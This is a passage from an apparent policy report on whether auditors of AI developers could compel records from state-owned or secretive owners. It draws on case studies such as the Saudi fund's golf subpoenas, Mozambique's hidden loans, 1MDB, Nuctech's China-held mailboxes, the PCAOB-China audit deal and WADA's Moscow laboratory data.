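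Emirati officials also warned the British government that a severe outcome could reduce the UAE's interest in investing in Britain, according to Goal's *Secret meeting revealed! Manchester City chairman met UK minister*, which relies on Bloomberg. Sports Illustrated reports that British civil servants later prepared for a failed appeal and possible strain in relations with the UAE. Neither Leicester nor Chelsea's new owners could make a comparable threat. Nothing public suggests that the pressure influenced the commission, which ruled against the club on almost everything. A government department deciding whether to ban a state-owned AI developer might find such pressure harder to ignore.

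### What the contract obtained

The League got the records without a statute and without needing Abu Dhabi to open its government files. This is strong evidence that contractual access can work even when a rich, state-connected company resists. But City was an English company with its business in England, and it had a great deal to lose by leaving the Premier League, which it could not easily replace. A developer with a large home market and a government willing to fund it could leave an AI association much more easily.

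The type of record also helped. The club received the disputed money and had to plan around it, so its own files contained evidence about its owner's payments. An AI developer's files might likewise show what its sovereign fund had paid or lent, even if the fund kept its own copies secret. The developer's files would be less likely to include logs from computers in the fund's building.

But the contract did not expose the scheme. City filed accounts with the League throughout the nine seasons, yet the League found out from stolen emails. The commission found that the club had concealed its finances from its auditors as well as from football's regulators. The *Companies Act 2006* lets auditors demand information from a British company and its staff, and makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly mislead them. The case therefore doesn't show that a law would have exposed the payments sooner.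 Both the League's contractual access and the auditors' statutory access depended on someone knowing what to ask for.

An AI auditor can't rely on a hacker to expose hidden records. It could protect employees who report them, compare a developer's accounts with those of its suppliers, or pick some transactions at random and trace the money to its source. Such checks would give it a reason to invoke a duty to cooperate before a scandal broke. Even then, it would need the records quickly. The last season in City's case ended in May 2018, and the League published the findings more than eight years later. With the same delay, an auditor investigating a model trained in 2026 would report in 2034.

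## Do state ownership and secrecy defeat a demand for records?

Much of the evidence against Manchester City was in its own files. In other disputes, the important records were held by a sovereign fund, a security service, a ministry or a parent company in China. Four of these concern golf in the United States, secret loans in Mozambique, a state fund in Malaysia and security scanners in the European Union. A business rival and the US Senate made separate demands for records as a result of the golf dispute.

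| Dispute | Who asked, and with what power | What the holders kept back | What the askers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf lawsuit, 2022–23 | The PGA Tour, with court subpoenas | The Saudi fund's files and its governor's testimony | Two favourable rulings, then a settlement before disclosure |
| Senate inquiry, 2023–25 | A subcommittee, with congressional subpoenas | Thousands of the fund's consultants' records | Heavily redacted files and one uninformative interview |
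| Mozambique, 2016–17 | Kroll, a private firm working under the public prosecutor | Information from the security service, finance ministry and banks | Estimates of overcharging and fees, but no explanation for about $500 million |
| Malaysia, 2010–18 | Private auditors and the Auditor General, both with legal rights of access | Documents about overseas investments, then the official report itself | Accounts that two audit firms later disowned, and a report that stayed secret for two years |
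| European Union, since 2024 | The European Commission, with inspection powers and fines | 21 mailboxes on servers in China | Evidence from the company's European offices |

### The Saudi fund's immunity claim

In August 2022 a group of professional golfers sued the PGA Tour, which runs the main American men's circuit, for punishing players who joined a new league, LIV Golf. LIV joined the lawsuit, and the Tour counterclaimed that LIV had paid golfers to break their contracts. The Tour subpoenaed Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which backed LIV and now controls HUMAIN, and the fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan. Neither was then a party to the lawsuit.

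Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered disclosure in February 2023. She found that the fund had been the moving force behind LIV's founding, funding and operation, not a "mere investor", according to Global Golf Post's *Ruling LIV Golf must comply with PGA Tour subpoenas*. Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered the fund's objections afresh and rejected them in April in *Order Denying the Public Investment Fund of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2023).

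Both sides accepted that the fund counted as a foreign state under American immunity law, so the Tour had to show that an exception applied. Freeman relied on the exception for commercial activity abroad that has a direct effect in the United States. The fund had created LIV, paid all its start-up costs, backed it with $2 billion and helped negotiate players' contracts. As a direct result, golfers signed long, exclusive contracts with LIV and could no longer meet their obligations to the Tour.

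The fund replied that LIV had done these things and that the fund's own conduct wasn't the core of the lawsuit. Freeman held that the "core" test belongs to a different part of the exception, which covers commercial activity inside the United States. She also found plenty of evidence of the fund's own conduct. Al-Rumayyan's claim to a separate immunity for foreign officials also failed, partly because his evidence about a golf league wouldn't bind the Saudi state.

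Freeman accepted that Saudi law made the information confidential but thought other considerations outweighed this. Van Keulen had already narrowed the requests and allowed the fund to comply in Riyadh instead of New York. LIV didn't have all the same documents, and the fund had set out to profit from the American market. The fund's legal expert cited a Saudi decision to punish leaks of official documents severely, but Freeman saw nothing to suggest that Saudi Arabia would prosecute officials for obeying a valid court order that restricted who could see the files.

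A sovereign fund that founded an AI developer, paid for its machines and negotiated with its American customers would have trouble distinguishing itself from the fund in this case. But an auditor would face two difficulties that the Tour didn't. First, a secret training run in Riyadh may have no direct effect in the United States until someone sells or misuses the model there. Second, the developer might have military customers. The fund had cited an earlier case about a research institute that developed weapons for the French and German governments. Freeman thought a golf league was very different from that institute, but an AI developer with military customers would be much more like it.

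The fund appealed immediately, as Bloomberg Law's *Saudi Sovereign Fund Appeals PGA Subpoena After Losing Challenge* (2023) reported. In early June the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused the Tour's request to dismiss the appeal. Golf Channel's *LIV Golf vs PGA Tour antitrust case has reached appeals roadblock* predicted a long delay. On 5 June, Lawson (2023), in *Saudi Fund's Subpoena Challenge Clears Early 9th Circ. Hurdle*, reported that the appeal was still alive. The next day, the Tour and the fund announced a plan to combine their businesses. They soon asked the court to dismiss all their claims permanently, according to PYMNTS. The Ninth Circuit therefore never ruled on immunity, and the fund avoided both disclosure and its governor's deposition.

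*The PGA Tour and LIV Deal* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, suggests that avoiding the deposition may have been one of the fund's main motives for a deal. The timing fits, since a representative of the fund renewed the push for a deal about a week after Freeman's ruling, but the fund had also spent heavily on a rival league and had good commercial reasons to make peace. Whatever the motive, the Tour was free to give up its demand in exchange for something it wanted more. A customer or competitor that won access to an AI developer's records could do the same, and outsiders who had hoped to learn from the case could not prevent it.

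### Subpoenas to the fund's advisers

The Senate subcommittee opened its own inquiry within days of the golf deal. When it invited Al-Rumayyan to testify, the fund's lawyers first cited scheduling conflicts, then said that he was a minister and had to obey Saudi confidentiality law. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, told its members that the fund had refused for three months to cooperate voluntarily (Blumenthal, 2023, *Issuance of Subpoena to Saudi Arabian Public Investment Fund's United States Subsidiary*).

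The subcommittee turned to companies it could reach more easily. It subpoenaed USSA International, the fund's subsidiary in New York, and in November 2023 it subpoenaed four consultants: Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, M. Klein & Company and Teneo. The Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations will continue its inquiry* calls these companies "entities over which it has incontrovertible jurisdiction". The fund's lawyers called the subpoenas an attempt to get round Saudi sovereignty.

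On 30 November the fund sued each consultant in a Saudi administrative court. The court issued temporary injunctions against disclosure, and later made them permanent, on the ground that giving the papers to foreigners could harm the kingdom's interests. The subcommittee had extended its deadline to 3 January 2024 (Blumenthal, 2024, *Memorandum from Chairman Blumenthal to Members of PSI*), but the consultants still didn't comply in full.

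Their executives explained why at a hearing that February. Michael Klein said that he and his staff could face 20 years in prison, and that he would not take that risk or "impose [it] on my employees", according to NBC Sports' *Executives testify staff could face prison if they reveal Saudi work*. BCG and McKinsey also feared for people living in Saudi Arabia. According to the fund's court filings, its contracts required that the consultants' employees be treated as Saudi public employees while they worked for the fund. A state fund could put the same term into its contracts with a cloud provider or an accountant, and so bring a foreign company's staff under the state's secrecy law before anyone asked for a record.

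The consultants produced few documents, many of them heavily redacted. The subcommittee's staff say that most were useless, including news clippings, calendar invitations, duplicates and blank records. They also say that each firm admitted withholding thousands of relevant documents. USSA also withheld files at the fund's direction. One of its officials gave a voluntary interview but couldn't say anything substantial about the fund's American investments.

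The staff report is a partisan document with its own view of Saudi influence, and BCG (2025) denies that its work aimed to influence American opinion. But BCG doesn't dispute the main point about access. It says it was caught between the subpoena and the Saudi injunctions and did everything it lawfully could for both governments.

Freeman had found no evidence that Saudi Arabia would punish someone for obeying an American order. Eight months later, the fund obtained injunctions that provided much better evidence of that risk. There is no proof that it had her ruling in mind. An American court might give little weight to an injunction requested by the party withholding the records. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court considered it relevant whether a company had deliberately sought out a foreign legal obstacle. The consultants could reply that the fund sought these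 injunctions over their objections. NBC Sports reported that a challenge was pending in the Saudi court at the time of the hearing.

The Senate's experience weakens the Argentine bank case's suggestion that an auditor should start with a private firm that has a large American business. BCG and McKinsey both have one, and they obeyed the Saudi court. But they hadn't yet faced a comparable American threat, since the Saudi side threatened prison while the Senate held a hearing. The Senate can ask a federal judge to enforce a subpoena against a private company, and a company that defies the judge risks contempt. The full Senate must first vote to do this, and it apparently never did. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what the companies would do if a judge were fining them every day.

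### The missing $500 million in Mozambique

In 2013 and 2014, three Mozambican state companies, ProIndicus, Ematum and MAM, borrowed about $2 billion with government guarantees, much of it in secret. The money was supposed to pay for fishing boats, coastal security and shipyards. After the full debt came to light in 2016, the country's public prosecutor requested an independent audit as part of a criminal inquiry, according to a press release published by Club of Mozambique. The Swedish embassy appointed the investigations firm Kroll, which worked under the prosecutor's direction and produced *Independent audit related to loans contracted by ProIndicus S.A., EMATUM S.A* (2017).

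Mozambique's own prosecutor had requested the audit, and other parts of the same state obstructed it. The security service (SISE) controlled all three companies, and a senior SISE official, António Carlos do Rosário, ran them. *Mozambique 374* (Mozambique News Reports & Clippings, 2017) reports that he refused to give Kroll information. *Mozambique 373* (Hanlon, 2017) reports that SISE itself, the finance ministry and banks also refused. The main official reason was national security. Club of Mozambique reported that the companies supplied some accounting data, but that their bank statements, loan agreements and supplier contracts were incomplete.

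Kroll could still test the prices. ProIndicus had a one-page invoice for about $612 million, according to Mozambique News Reports & Clippings' *Mozambique 381* (2017). An expert hired by Kroll valued the boats, aircraft and other goods supplied to ProIndicus and Ematum at about $505 million, while the invoices came to about $1.2 billion. Kroll calculated the overcharge at $713 million. Privinvest, the main contractor, said it had cooperated with the audit and charged its other customers comparable prices, according to Sweetcrude Reports. An auditor of AI developers could use the same method on chips a fund bought, even if the invoice contained no detail, because chips have a market price.

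Comparing prices didn't help explain money with no visible purchase. Do Rosário, the defence ministry and the finance ministry gave inconsistent accounts of how they had used $500 million from the Ematum loan, and the documents they supplied didn't resolve the inconsistencies. Kroll, quoted by Macau Daily Times, said that at least $500 million of spending "of a potentially sensitive nature" remained "unaudited and unexplained". That was about a quarter of what the companies had borrowed.

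The Centre for Public Integrity, a Mozambican campaign group, wrote that the government had barely tried to work with Kroll (CIP, 2018). Its director, Adriano Nuvunga, pointed out that the president outranked do Rosário. The president could presumably have ordered him to answer, so it is hard to blame the refusal on one stubborn official or on a secrecy rule that nobody could waive.

The prosecutor's office published a summary in June 2017. The IMF (2017) called it an important step towards transparency but noted gaps in the information about how the companies had spent the money. By September a scan of the full report was circulating online. According to Mozambique News Reports & Clippings' *Mozambique 382* (2017), the scan listed changes made to the summary after negotiations with lawyers for Palomar, a company whose role in the loans Kroll had examined. The main report apparently did not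 change.

A power to compel foreign banks to produce records would probably have helped Kroll. American prosecutors have such a power, and an indictment unsealed in 2019 alleged that participants had diverted at least $200 million of the loans into bribes and kickbacks. A stronger legal power over SISE might have achieved less, because the Mozambican prosecutor already had powers of investigation and still published the summary without filling the gap.

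### Malaysia's changing auditors and its secret report

Malaysia's finance ministry owned all of 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), an investment company. The prime minister, Najib Razak, was also finance minister and chaired 1MDB's advisory board. American prosecutors later alleged that officials and their associates had stolen more than $4.5 billion from the company.

Malaysian company law entitled 1MDB's private auditors to see its records and demand explanations from its officers. But the finance ministry was the only shareholder, so the government could replace the auditors. Ernst & Young left in 2010 without signing the first accounts, after raising questions about a joint venture with an oil company called PetroSaudi. KPMG took over and signed three years of accounts. 1MDB replaced KPMG around the end of 2013, when the firm wanted more evidence about a $2.3 billion investment held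 through the Cayman Islands. Deloitte then signed the next two years of accounts.

Deloitte said in July 2016 that nobody should rely on its audit opinions on 1MDB, days after the US Department of Justice sued to seize assets it had traced to the company. KPMG did the same in 2018 and said that 1MDB had withheld documents from it. A qualified opinion or a disclaimer protects readers only if the auditor knows that something is missing and stays in the job long enough to report it.

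Malaysia's Auditor General also examined 1MDB. He had statutory powers and didn't depend on the company for business, but his staff still failed to obtain some of the overseas bank records they wanted. He finished his report in March 2016, and the government classified it under the *Official Secrets Act 1972*, which kept it from the public, though members of a parliamentary committee could read it.

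In May 2018 Najib's coalition lost an election, and the new government declassified the report within a week. Malaysia's national security needs had probably not changed so much in that time. The new Auditor General later said that officials had removed passages before the committee saw the report, including one that placed Low Taek Jho, the businessman American prosecutors accused of directing the fraud, at a board meeting. Prosecutors charged Najib and a former 1MDB chief executive over the changes, and a court acquitted both in 2023.

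In the 1MDB case, more power to demand records would have helped only a little. The private auditors needed protection against dismissal, and the Auditor General needed a right to publish that the prime minister could not suspend. Foreign banks held much of the information that both had missed, because 1MDB's money had moved through accounts in several countries, including the United States. Investigators in those countries didn't need Malaysia's permission to see the banks' records.

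### Mailboxes in China

Nuctech, which makes security scanners, is partly owned by the Chinese state, as Agence Europe's *Nuctech takes European Commission to court over foreign subsidy investigation* notes. In April 2024 European Commission officials arrived unannounced to inspect its offices in Poland and the Netherlands under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which took effect in 2023. They suspected that foreign subsidies had given the company an unfair advantage in Europe.

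The officials asked for the mailboxes of several employees of the two subsidiaries, all Chinese citizens. Nuctech refused because the emails were on its parent company's servers in China, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission's Extensive Dawn Raid Powers* (2024). The Commission told Nuctech to preserve the emails and repeated the demand. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies* reports that Nuctech said it couldn't hand them over without breaking Chinese law.

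Fines for obstructing an inspection can reach 1 percent of a company's annual turnover, plus up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with an annual turnover of €500 million would risk a fine of €5 million plus about €68,000 a day, which a state could easily pay if it considered the records important.

Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it in the meantime. The court's president refused the suspension on 12 August 2024. Junck, Simon and colleagues read his order as establishing that the EU can require subsidiaries to provide emails held by an overseas parent, because EU law covers conduct abroad that has significant effects in Europe. That reading is somewhat overstated, because the president was deciding only whether to suspend the inspection decision, and the full court can still disagree with him about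 whether it was lawful.

He was not persuaded that Chinese law left the company with no choice. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* concludes that companies in this position may need to ask the Chinese authorities for an exemption, or risk penalties from both the EU and China. Nuctech appealed, but in March 2025 the EU's highest court also refused to intervene, because the company hadn't shown urgency, according to MLex's *Nuctech loses interim case at EU Court of Justice against subsidy raid* (2025).

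The Commission continued without the mailboxes. It opened an in-depth investigation on 11 December 2025, as Agence Europe's *Unfair foreign subsidies* reported. Article 16 of the Foreign SubsidiesRegulation also lets it decide a case on the facts available. If a company under investigation, expressly including a state-controlled one, fails to provide the information needed to judge whether a state payment benefited it, the Commission may treat the payment as a benefit. This amounts to an adverse inference written into law, and officials do not have to argue about why the company withheld the document. A similar AI rule could treat a shareholder's undisclosed machines as available for training, but officials would still need some evidence that the machines existed.

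The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. Nuctech argued that companies should be free to organise their own computer systems, and the Commission's lawyers replied that businesses active in Europe must not hinder efforts to police subsidies (Crofts, 2026, *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*). The judges also asked whether Nuctech could separately challenge the later demands for 21 mailboxes. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* describes hosting email on a group's global servers as standard for multinationals, so Nuctech may not have chosen this arrangement to frustrate inspectors. But an AI developer that wanted to frustrate them could keep its training logs with its parent company and give its European staff remote access.

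A month after the hearing, on 15 May, China's Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's cross-border demands improper. No organisation or individual may implement them or help others to do so, according to the text in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*. The ministry threatened "firm countermeasures" and said that the Commission had sought excessive information from inside China, as reported in Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). Until then, Nuctech could in principle have asked for permission to export the emails. The declaration makes permission very unlikely. It also turns an argument about one company's email into a dispute between governments. By July, Stoian's *Raiduri UE, suspiciuni de spionaj și un ordin secret de la Beijing* (2026), which summarises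 reporting by The New York Times, was calling it a major trade dispute.

### What a statutory power would have changed

Immunity blocked less in these cases than supporters of the third view might expect. Only the Saudi fund claimed it in court, and two judges rejected the claim, though the fund's appeal delayed the case long enough for a settlement. The consultants in the Senate case and Nuctech's subsidiaries were ordinary companies that mainly argued that foreign law prevented them from complying.

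Secrecy law blocked demands for records more effectively than state ownership did, especially when it threatened people the state could punish. But its effect is hard to separate from what the state wanted as owner. The Saudi fund approved some documents for release and went to court to block the rest. Malaysia's new government opened the Auditor General's report almost immediately. Judges are therefore right to ask whether a company has sought permission to release its records, although a state that owns the company can have that permission refused.

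In Mozambique, officials didn't answer demands for records, and nobody with power over them made them answer, so they needed neither immunity nor a court order. If a security service holds an AI developer's records, the same thing could happen even when the government has publicly welcomed an audit.

A statutory power would probably have fixed two of the failures. It could have helped Kroll obtain records from banks and contractors, at least in countries willing to enforce the demand. A public regulator, unlike the PGA Tour, would have had no golf business to merge and so less reason to drop its subpoenas. The others seeking records already had legal powers, but Malaysia's auditors needed independence and the Senate needed to take its subpoenas to a judge. The Commission may still get the mailboxes it requested, but a law that lets it decide without them could be more useful than a larger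 fine.

These disputes became public because someone refused to hand over records. State-owned companies that comply attract no litigation, so the cases can't show how often a demand succeeds.

No American appeals court has decided whether a foreign state's fund must produce records for a lawsuit to which it isn't a party. The golf settlement left that question open, and Freeman's order doesn't bind other judges. A ruling on whether a private adviser can rely on an injunction that its state client obtained would be at least as valuable, because an AI auditor is more likely to be able to reach a cloud provider or a bank than a sovereign fund.

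In Europe, the General Court's judgment in Nuctech's case should settle whether inspectors can demand data that a subsidiary's staff use but its parent stores abroad. Simmons & Simmons described the main case as pending in June 2026. On 16 July, the EU's highest court ruled in a Portuguese case that competition inspectors don't need a judge's prior approval to seize business emails if the law provides enough safeguards. According to Mondaq's *New CJEU Guidance On Dawn Raid Powers And Seizure Of Business Emails*, the Portuguese case was about privacy, so it doesn't answer Nuctech's objection about servers in China.

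Even a clear victory for the Commission may leave open the most important question, which is whether a direct order from the owning state excuses a company for withholding records. EU courts normally judge a decision on the law and facts at the time officials made it, which here means 2024, two years before China's declaration. The judges would have to answer the question if the Commission now fined Nuctech for continuing to withhold the mailboxes and Nuctech challenged the fine.

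## Can the threat of exclusion open records that law cannot?

A regulator that can't obtain emails held in China still controls who does business in its own market. It can set a market-access condition, under which a firm may list, sell or compete only if inspectors can see its records. The regulator needs no jurisdiction over the foreign government. That government can still refuse, but its companies or athletes will then be excluded.

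American regulators used the threat of exclusion to obtain the audit papers of Chinese companies, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) used it to obtain data from a laboratory in Moscow. The Chinese and Russian governments had withheld these records for years. But several of China's largest state-owned companies left the New York Stock Exchange around the time the inspections began, and someone in Moscow altered the laboratory's data before WADA could copy it.

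### Punishing the auditors

For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong whose clients sold shares in New York. The authorities often cited state-secrets laws, according to DLA Piper (2022). Compliance Week reports that executives who gave audit documents to foreign regulators risked long prison terms.

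The SEC first tried to punish the accounting firms. In 2011 Deloitte's Shanghai firm refused a subpoena for its working papers on Longtop Financial Technologies, a software company suspected of fraud. In May 2012 the SEC opened a case against the firm over another client. In December it brought a broader case against the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC and BDO for withholding papers on nine companies under investigation. The firms said Chinese law forbade them to hand the papers over.

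An SEC administrative judge, Cameron Elliot, ruled against the five firms in January 2014. He had little sympathy for them, since they had built profitable American practices knowing that they might be unable to obey an American demand. He censured all five and barred the affiliates of the four largest networks from SEC work for six months. The firms appealed, so the bar never took effect. By then China's securities regulator had begun to pass some papers to the SEC, and in February 2015 the four firms settled for $500,000 each and agreed to procedures for future requests. The SEC kept the right to restart the case.

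The threat therefore produced papers for particular investigations, but not the routine inspections that the PCAOB wanted. It was also awkward to carry out, because a six-month bar would have left many large Chinese companies looking for a new auditor at once, including companies that nobody suspected of wrongdoing.

### A trading ban with a clock

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented about 2.2 billion yuan of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which moved the threat of exclusion from auditors to their clients. Each year the PCAOB decides whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If so, the SEC identifies the companies that use those firms. If a company is identified three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in its securities. An identified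 company must also disclose how much of its stock governments own and name any Chinese Communist Party officials on its board.

The PCAOB found in December 2021 that China was obstructing its audit inspections, so trading bans could have begun in 2024. Roughly 200 companies, together worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, were at risk, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. Many were private companies with no say over Chinese secrecy policy, but they had a strong reason to lobby the officials who set it.

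China signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three main terms. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, its staff would see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and they could question anyone who had worked on the audits. Inspectors could view but not copy some sensitive data, but nobody could redact it, according to the SEC's *Statement of Protocol*.

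More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, and its chair, Erica Williams, said that only the leverage of the 2020 Act had made the access possible (PCAOB (2022)). The PCAOB had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim, since China had refused access for over a decade and gave way within two years of the Act. Later that month Congress reduced the time before a refusal leads to bans from three years to two.

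In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits it had inspected. Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the client's accounts or financial controls, but the accounts may still be correct. The sample was small, and the PCAOB doesn't normally choose audits at random. Williams said the deficiency rates resembled those in other countries that the PCAOB had inspected for the first time.

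The results are some evidence that the access was real, because a government that had cleaned up the files in advance would probably have left fewer problems in them. But removing pages crudely could add to the problems found. If a folder contains no evidence that the auditor checked a loan, the auditor may have skipped the check, or someone may have taken the page out. Interviews with the audit staff can help show which happened, though staff who fear prosecution at home may not be candid.

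### Did the state-owned companies leave to avoid inspection?

On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Orrick's *Capital Markets Alert* (2022) lists them as the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec, Sinopec's petrochemical subsidiary in Shanghai, China Life Insurance and the Aluminum Corporation of China. The companies blamed low trading volumes, high costs and regulatory burdens, according to the South China Morning Post's *China Life Insurance, PetroChina and Sinopec to delist from NYSE*. SweetCrude Reports noted at the time that none of their statements mentioned the audit dispute.

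The timing suggests a connection. The consultant Kyle Sullivan predicted in BioCentury's *Signs of a breakthrough in China audit deal* (2022) that the departures would ease Beijing's fear that American inspectors might pick companies "too sensitive to inspect". He said this before the agreement, which let the PCAOB choose freely which audits to inspect, so his explanation deserves more weight than one offered afterwards.

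The companies' own explanation is plausible too. Their shares traded mainly in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and state-owned oil companies and insurers had little need of American investors. Two more state-owned companies, China Eastern Airlines and China Southern Airlines, left in 2023, after the PCAOB had announced full access. The South China Morning Post's *Value of Chinese businesses listed on US stock exchanges dropped significantly* attributes the drop partly to pressure from Beijing on state firms to return home. The airlines' departure is hard to interpret. They had no reason to follow if the earlier exits were meant only to make a deal possible, but they did have a reason if the government wanted to keep state companies away from yearly inspections.

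Williams had said that summer that delisting wouldn't affect the inspections, because inspectors would be looking at past audits. The eight audits inspected in Hong Kong included audits of large state-owned enterprises. The PCAOB doesn't name the companies whose audits it inspects, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the five were among them. At most, leaving spared the five inspection of their later audits.

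A list reproduced by the USC US-China Institute (2021) shows eight national-level state-owned enterprises on the main American exchanges in May 2021. The five and the two airlines account for seven. The eighth appears to have been Huaneng Power International, which announced its own exit in June 2022. Private Chinese companies left at a much lower rate, although they faced the same inspections and many of the same listing costs. This suggests that the owner made the decision, and avoiding future inspections was probably one of its reasons. Proving this would require the companies' board papers or the government's instructions to them, which outsiders can't get.

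The departures removed a great deal from the inspectors' reach. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2022) reports that the total value of Chinese companies on American exchanges fell from $1.4 trillion to $775.6 billion in the third quarter of 2022, mainly because state-owned companies left. The number of companies rose by one, to 262. The dollar figures apparently count each company's whole value, including shares that never traded in New York, so they overstate what American investors gave up.

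Companies that wanted to stay listed in New York could also change auditors. The Securities Law Blog's *Final Rules On The Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2022) reports that some switched to auditors in the United States or elsewhere, and BOFIT (2022), a Bank of Finland research institute, noted that companies with auditors outside China faced no ban. An AI developer could similarly train its models with a cloud provider whose logs inspectors can reach. Alibaba prepared for exclusion by upgrading its Hong Kong listing, which made a future ban in New York less of a threat.

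### Is the access still complete?

By 2025 the PCAOB had inspected the firms that audit 99 percent of US-listed Chinese companies by market value, according to *The Appropriate Legal Process for the Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* (2025) by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research group. That share covers only the companies that stayed listed, and the Committee counted at least 13 that had left voluntarily. It also warned that outsiders could see little of how much access the inspectors had, and asked the PCAOB to publish more about it. Four years of inspections are therefore better evidence that China let inspectors in than that it showed them everything.

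In July 2025 the chairmen of two US congressional committees wrote that significant gaps remained despite the agreement (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Scott Demand Answers from SEC and PCAOB*, 2025). The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators in February 2026 that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). It was the first visit to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement, and the American side insisted that cooperation still depended on complete access (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

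If the PCAOB found obstruction again, the ban would also hurt Americans. The Committee put American investors' holdings of US-listed Chinese shares at about $620 billion and warned that Chinese investors might sell American securities in retaliation. The SEC has to impose a ban after two years of obstruction, but the PCAOB has to judge whether access is complete, and its members will know the harm that a finding of obstruction would cause. An ambiguous refusal, such as a slow answer or a missing folder, is therefore harder to punish than an outright one.

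The threat could also lose force if compliance stops protecting a company's listing. In July 2026 the same two chairmen asked the SEC to consider restricting listed Chinese companies on national security grounds, after the Pentagon added 65 entities to its list of Chinese military companies (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Sen. Rick Scott Call on SEC to Restrict Capital Flows*, 2026). Such a restriction may be justified, but a company that expects to lose its listing whatever it discloses has no reason to press its government for openness.

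### The Moscow laboratory

WADA has less legal power than the PCAOB. It is a private foundation under Swiss law, funded by governments and the Olympic movement, and its authority comes from a code that sports bodies sign. It suspended Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, in November 2015, after investigators reported that officials had helped athletes to dope. Later inquiries found that the Moscow laboratory had concealed positive tests. WADA wanted the laboratory's database and the raw output of its instruments, which could show whose tests had been concealed.

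RUSADA couldn't supply the records because the laboratory had been sealed by Russia's Investigative Committee, a state criminal investigation agency that had never signed WADA's code. WADA still held RUSADA responsible for the state's cooperation. In September 2018 it reinstated RUSADA on condition that Russia hand over the data by 31 December. This was a weaker position than withholding reinstatement until the data arrived, as many athletes said. But under rules that took effect in April 2018, WADA could seek graded penalties for a breach, up to exclusion from major events, and the sports bodies that had signed the code would have to apply them.

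A WADA team went to Moscow in December and left without the data because officials said the team's equipment lacked certification under Russian law. The deadline passed before a second team finished copying the data on 17 January 2019. Five days later, WADA's executive committee decided not to punish the delay.

WADA could check the 2019 version of the laboratory's database because a whistleblower had given it a 2015 version in October 2017. When WADA's investigators and outside forensic experts compared the two, they found that the 2019 version lacked hundreds of suspicious results that appeared in the earlier one. Someone had also deleted or changed the underlying files, some of it in the weeks before WADA copied them, and had planted messages that appeared to show the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, extorting money from athletes. The Russian authorities blamed Rodchenkov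 and the workings of the computer system, but the experts rejected both explanations.

In December 2019 WADA imposed a four-year sanction that barred Russia's flag and anthem from the Olympics and world championships. RUSADA disputed it, but in December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled that RUSADA had failed to procure authentic data. So a signatory can be liable for records that its government controls, if the rules are clear enough. The court nevertheless halved the sanction to two years, citing proportionality and the need to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to compete clean. Russians who weren't serving a suspension could still compete under the initials of their Olympic committee, and their team finished fifth in the medal table at the Tokyo Games.

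The data was valuable despite the tampering. The leaked database could show that a result had vanished, but prosecuting individual athletes usually required the raw files as well. Sports bodies have since used the material to sanction more than 200 Russian athletes.

### When the threat works

Both inspecting bodies could withhold something the other side wanted. Chinese private companies wanted American capital, and Russia wanted its flag at the Olympics. China's state-owned companies had much less need for their New York listings, and they delisted. In the earlier inequality, B was small for them and C was probably large.

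A deadline helped in each case. China had negotiated over audit papers for years, and agreed to open them once a law set out when trading would stop. Russia had missed many vaguer requests, but handed over its data 17 days after the deadline. WADA's decision to forgive the delay may have been sensible, since it had just obtained the data, but it also gave the next country reason to think a deadline could slip.

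Neither value nor a deadline ensures that the records are genuine. Suppose honest disclosure would cost a developer C, being caught handing over altered records would cost it L, and the chance of being caught is q. A developer that cares only about these losses will alter the records when qL is less than C. If C is $100 million and L is $400 million (both invented figures), it will be honest only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. If a tribunal is likely to halve the penalty, L falls to $200 million and the threshold rises to 50 percent. If the auditor has no copy from elsewhere to compare the records with, the chance of being caught may be close to zero. WADA had announced in November 2017 that it had a copy of the database, which makes the Russian authorities' alterations look reckless or badly coordinated, although they may not have known exactly what WADA held.

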